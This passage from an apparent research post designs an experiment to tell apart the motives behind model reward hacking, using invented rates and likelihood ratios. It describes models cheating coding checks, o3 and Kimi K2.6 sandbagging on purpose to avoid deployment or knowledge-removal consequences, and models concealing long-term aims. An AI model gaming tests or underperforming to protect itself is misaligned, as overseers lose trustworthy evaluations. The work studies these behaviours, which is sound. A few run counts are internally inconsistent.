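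Each copy learns both facts, so it doesn't need to guess the panel's opinion from the program's behavior, or the reverse. All four copies then work on the same coding tasks, and the prompts don't mention the panel's opinion or the program's behavior. The next table shows how often each copy writes the special case, using invented numbers.

| | Panel approves | Panel disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Program gives full marks | 80% | 60% |
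| Program gives no marks | 30% | 14% |

Let L with two subscripts be the log-odds of the exploit in each cell. The first subscript is 1 if the program pays, and the second is 1 if the panel approves. The special case makes the work look equally finished in all four copies, and all four have the same history, so the terms for apparent success and habit cancel. This leaves

$$\beta_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{11}-L_{01})+(L_{10}-L_{00})\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(2.23+2.22) \approx 2.2$$

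$$\beta_E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{11}-L_{10})+(L_{01}-L_{00})\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98+0.97) \approx 1.0$$

In this example, the score multiplies the odds of cheating by about 9, and the panel's approval multiplies them by about 2.6. The model has both motives, and the score is the stronger one. A pure reward-seeker would cheat at the same rate in both columns, and a pure approval-seeker would cheat at the same rate in both rows. If all four rates were equal, the model could be acting from habit or seeking apparent success, and the experimenter would need a different test to distinguish them.

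The equation assumes that the effects of the two motives add up, which can be checked with this design. In the invented rates, the panel's approval has nearly the same effect whether or not the program rewards the behavior. If approval mattered only when the score was not at stake, the two differences inside the brackets would differ from each other, and averaging them would hide this. This could happen, because a model might try to please people in ordinary work but ignore their approval once it recognizes a scored task.

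Most of the practical difficulty comes from the panel, because a reward-seeker may suspect that experienced readers' opinions eventually influence training, whatever it reads in the documents. It would then follow the panel to get reward. The experimenter should ask each copy whether the panel affects its score, and distrust the results from any copy that answers yes.

The model may also never think of the panel. In Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiments, the checkpoints' chains of thought mentioned the grader's planted preferences far more often than anyone else's, and mentions of users, leadership and EU law stayed near zero. A small β_E could therefore mean that the model didn't think of the panel's opinion, rather than that it considered the opinion unimportant. However, poor recall of the panel might itself be a sign that the model has little wish to please it. In the same researchers'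 model organisms, each model best remembered the preferences of the authority it had learned to please, with 97 percent correct answers for the grader, 94 for users and 93 for OpenAI's leadership. To test whether the model is failing to think of the panel, the experimenter could add a file to every workspace stating that the panel will read the session, without describing what the panel likes.

Training on documents about cheating may make a model more honest, as seems to have happened to the early o3 checkpoint after it trained on many documents about honesty. It would therefore be sensible to run the design on a neutral choice, such as single or double quotation marks, before running it on the exploit. The amount of training data seems manageable. Højmark and colleagues used roughly 10 million tokens of documents for each preference. The two-by-two needs four such sets, two about the program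 and two about the panel, and each copy trains on two of them.

### How much a result would settle

How far a result favors one explanation over another depends on how different their predictions are. Suppose the experimenter runs only the copy that expects full marks for the exploit and disapproval from the panel, and that it cheats in 14 of 20 runs. These numbers, like the predictions that follow, are invented. If reward-seeking predicts cheating 80 percent of the time and approval-seeking 20 percent, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

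$$\frac{0.8^{14}\times 0.2^{6}}{0.2^{14}\times 0.8^{6}} = 4^{14-6} = 4^{8} = 65{,}536$$

If cheating is expected in 80 percent of runs under reward-seeking and 20 percent under approval-seeking, each run with cheating favors reward-seeking by 4 to 1, and each run without it favors approval-seeking by 4 to 1. When 11 of 14 runs show cheating, the surplus of eight favors reward-seeking by 4 to the eighth power, or about 65,500 to 1. If the expected rates are instead 60 and 40 percent, each run counts for only 1.5 to 1, and the same 14 runs favor reward-seeking by 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 to 1. A researcher who initially thought approval-seeking ten times as likely would end up thinking reward-seeking more than 6,500 times as likely in the first case and only about 2.6 times as likely in the second.

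Neither explanation predicts a specific number, so someone has to commit to predictions before the experiment. The 60 and 40 percent figures are probably closer to what a careful supporter of each view would accept. Habits will cause some cheating whatever the model believes, and some disbelief in the documents will make the copies behave more alike.

The ratio of 65,536 to 1 in favor of reward-seeking over approval-seeking also compares only those two explanations. A model with both motives might be expected to cheat 70 percent of the time in this cell, which fits the observed 14 runs in 20 better than the prediction for either motive alone. The data slightly favor this mixture over reward-seeking alone, which predicts 80 percent, by about 1.8 to 1. A habit of cheating 70 percent of the time in every cell fits equally well, and only results from the other three copies could distinguish it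 from a mixture of motives.

The runs are not fully independent either, because all 20 come from one copy of the model. If training gave that copy an unusual tendency toward special cases, every run would share it. The close agreement between Højmark and colleagues' repeated training runs is reassuring, but those training runs shared most of their documents. If the 20 runs were only as informative as 5 independent ones, the exponent would fall from 8 to 2 and the ratio from 65,536 to 16. Several copies per cell would therefore be more informative than many runs from one copy.

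### Motives outside the four

Even a well-run two-by-two experiment would misclassify a model that cheats for a reason the four explanations leave out. The best-studied possible example is o3's sandbagging. In Schoen and colleagues' study of training models not to scheme, the model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document saying that if it scores above 50 percent, it will face consequences such as not being deployed or having its knowledge of the subject removed. The released o3 sometimes failed on purpose. The researchers concluded that neither following instructions nor satisfying an assumed grader fully explained this, and that the model seemed to act at least partly to avoid the consequences.

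Others think o3 may have been confused about what the user wanted. In one version of the test, the prompt opened by saying the developers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, and the document then made deployment depend on a low score. A model trying to help might conclude that the user wanted a low score. When a separate group made two changes meant to remove this confusion, including adding a note that the developers had taken the thresholds out of the documentation, o3 stopped sandbagging. The group did not consider this result conclusive for o3.

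Schoen replied with results from prompts that did not mention deployment, with 200 samples for each version. In many of them, o3 still sandbagged significantly when the document threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the document gave a control consequence. This is fairly strong evidence that some of the sandbagging depended on what would happen to the model, but not that most of it did. The proportion matters because a model could seek a grader's approval on most tasks and protect itself on a few.

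Beliefs about consequences can have large effects in other models too. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying that the questions stood in for a test of dangerous capabilities and that developers would take a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. With the note alone, the model sandbagged on 43 percent of the questions. That rose to 96 percent after the researchers trained it on invented documents teaching that the evaluation had real consequences and that good performance would bring a penalty.

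The experiment shows that documents can change behavior sharply, which is encouraging for the two-by-two, but it doesn't identify a motive. A penalty could mean a lower reward, disapproval from the people running the test, or a threat to the model's future, and any of these would lead the model to answer badly on purpose.

The same uncertainty applies to a model that follows the score in every cell. In the discussion of the parity task, one commenter argued that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would game such an obvious test, since a model with long-term aims would not risk revealing itself. One of the researchers disagreed, arguing that the checkpoint had not yet had safety training, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned could have bad consequences. A model with long-term aims might have learned that going straight for the reward works, and might no longer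 need to think about why.

Adding a third factor to the two-by-two could address part of this. Half of the copies would also learn that developers retrain or replace models that score badly, and the other half would learn that scores have no effect on a model's future. A model that seeks the score for its own sake should cheat equally often in both halves, while one that uses the score to protect itself should cheat less when scores don't affect its future. This would raise the number of copies from four to eight, and the documents would have to teach each copy three facts well enough that it reliably recalls them during a coding task. Højmark and colleagues did not always achieve this with two facts.
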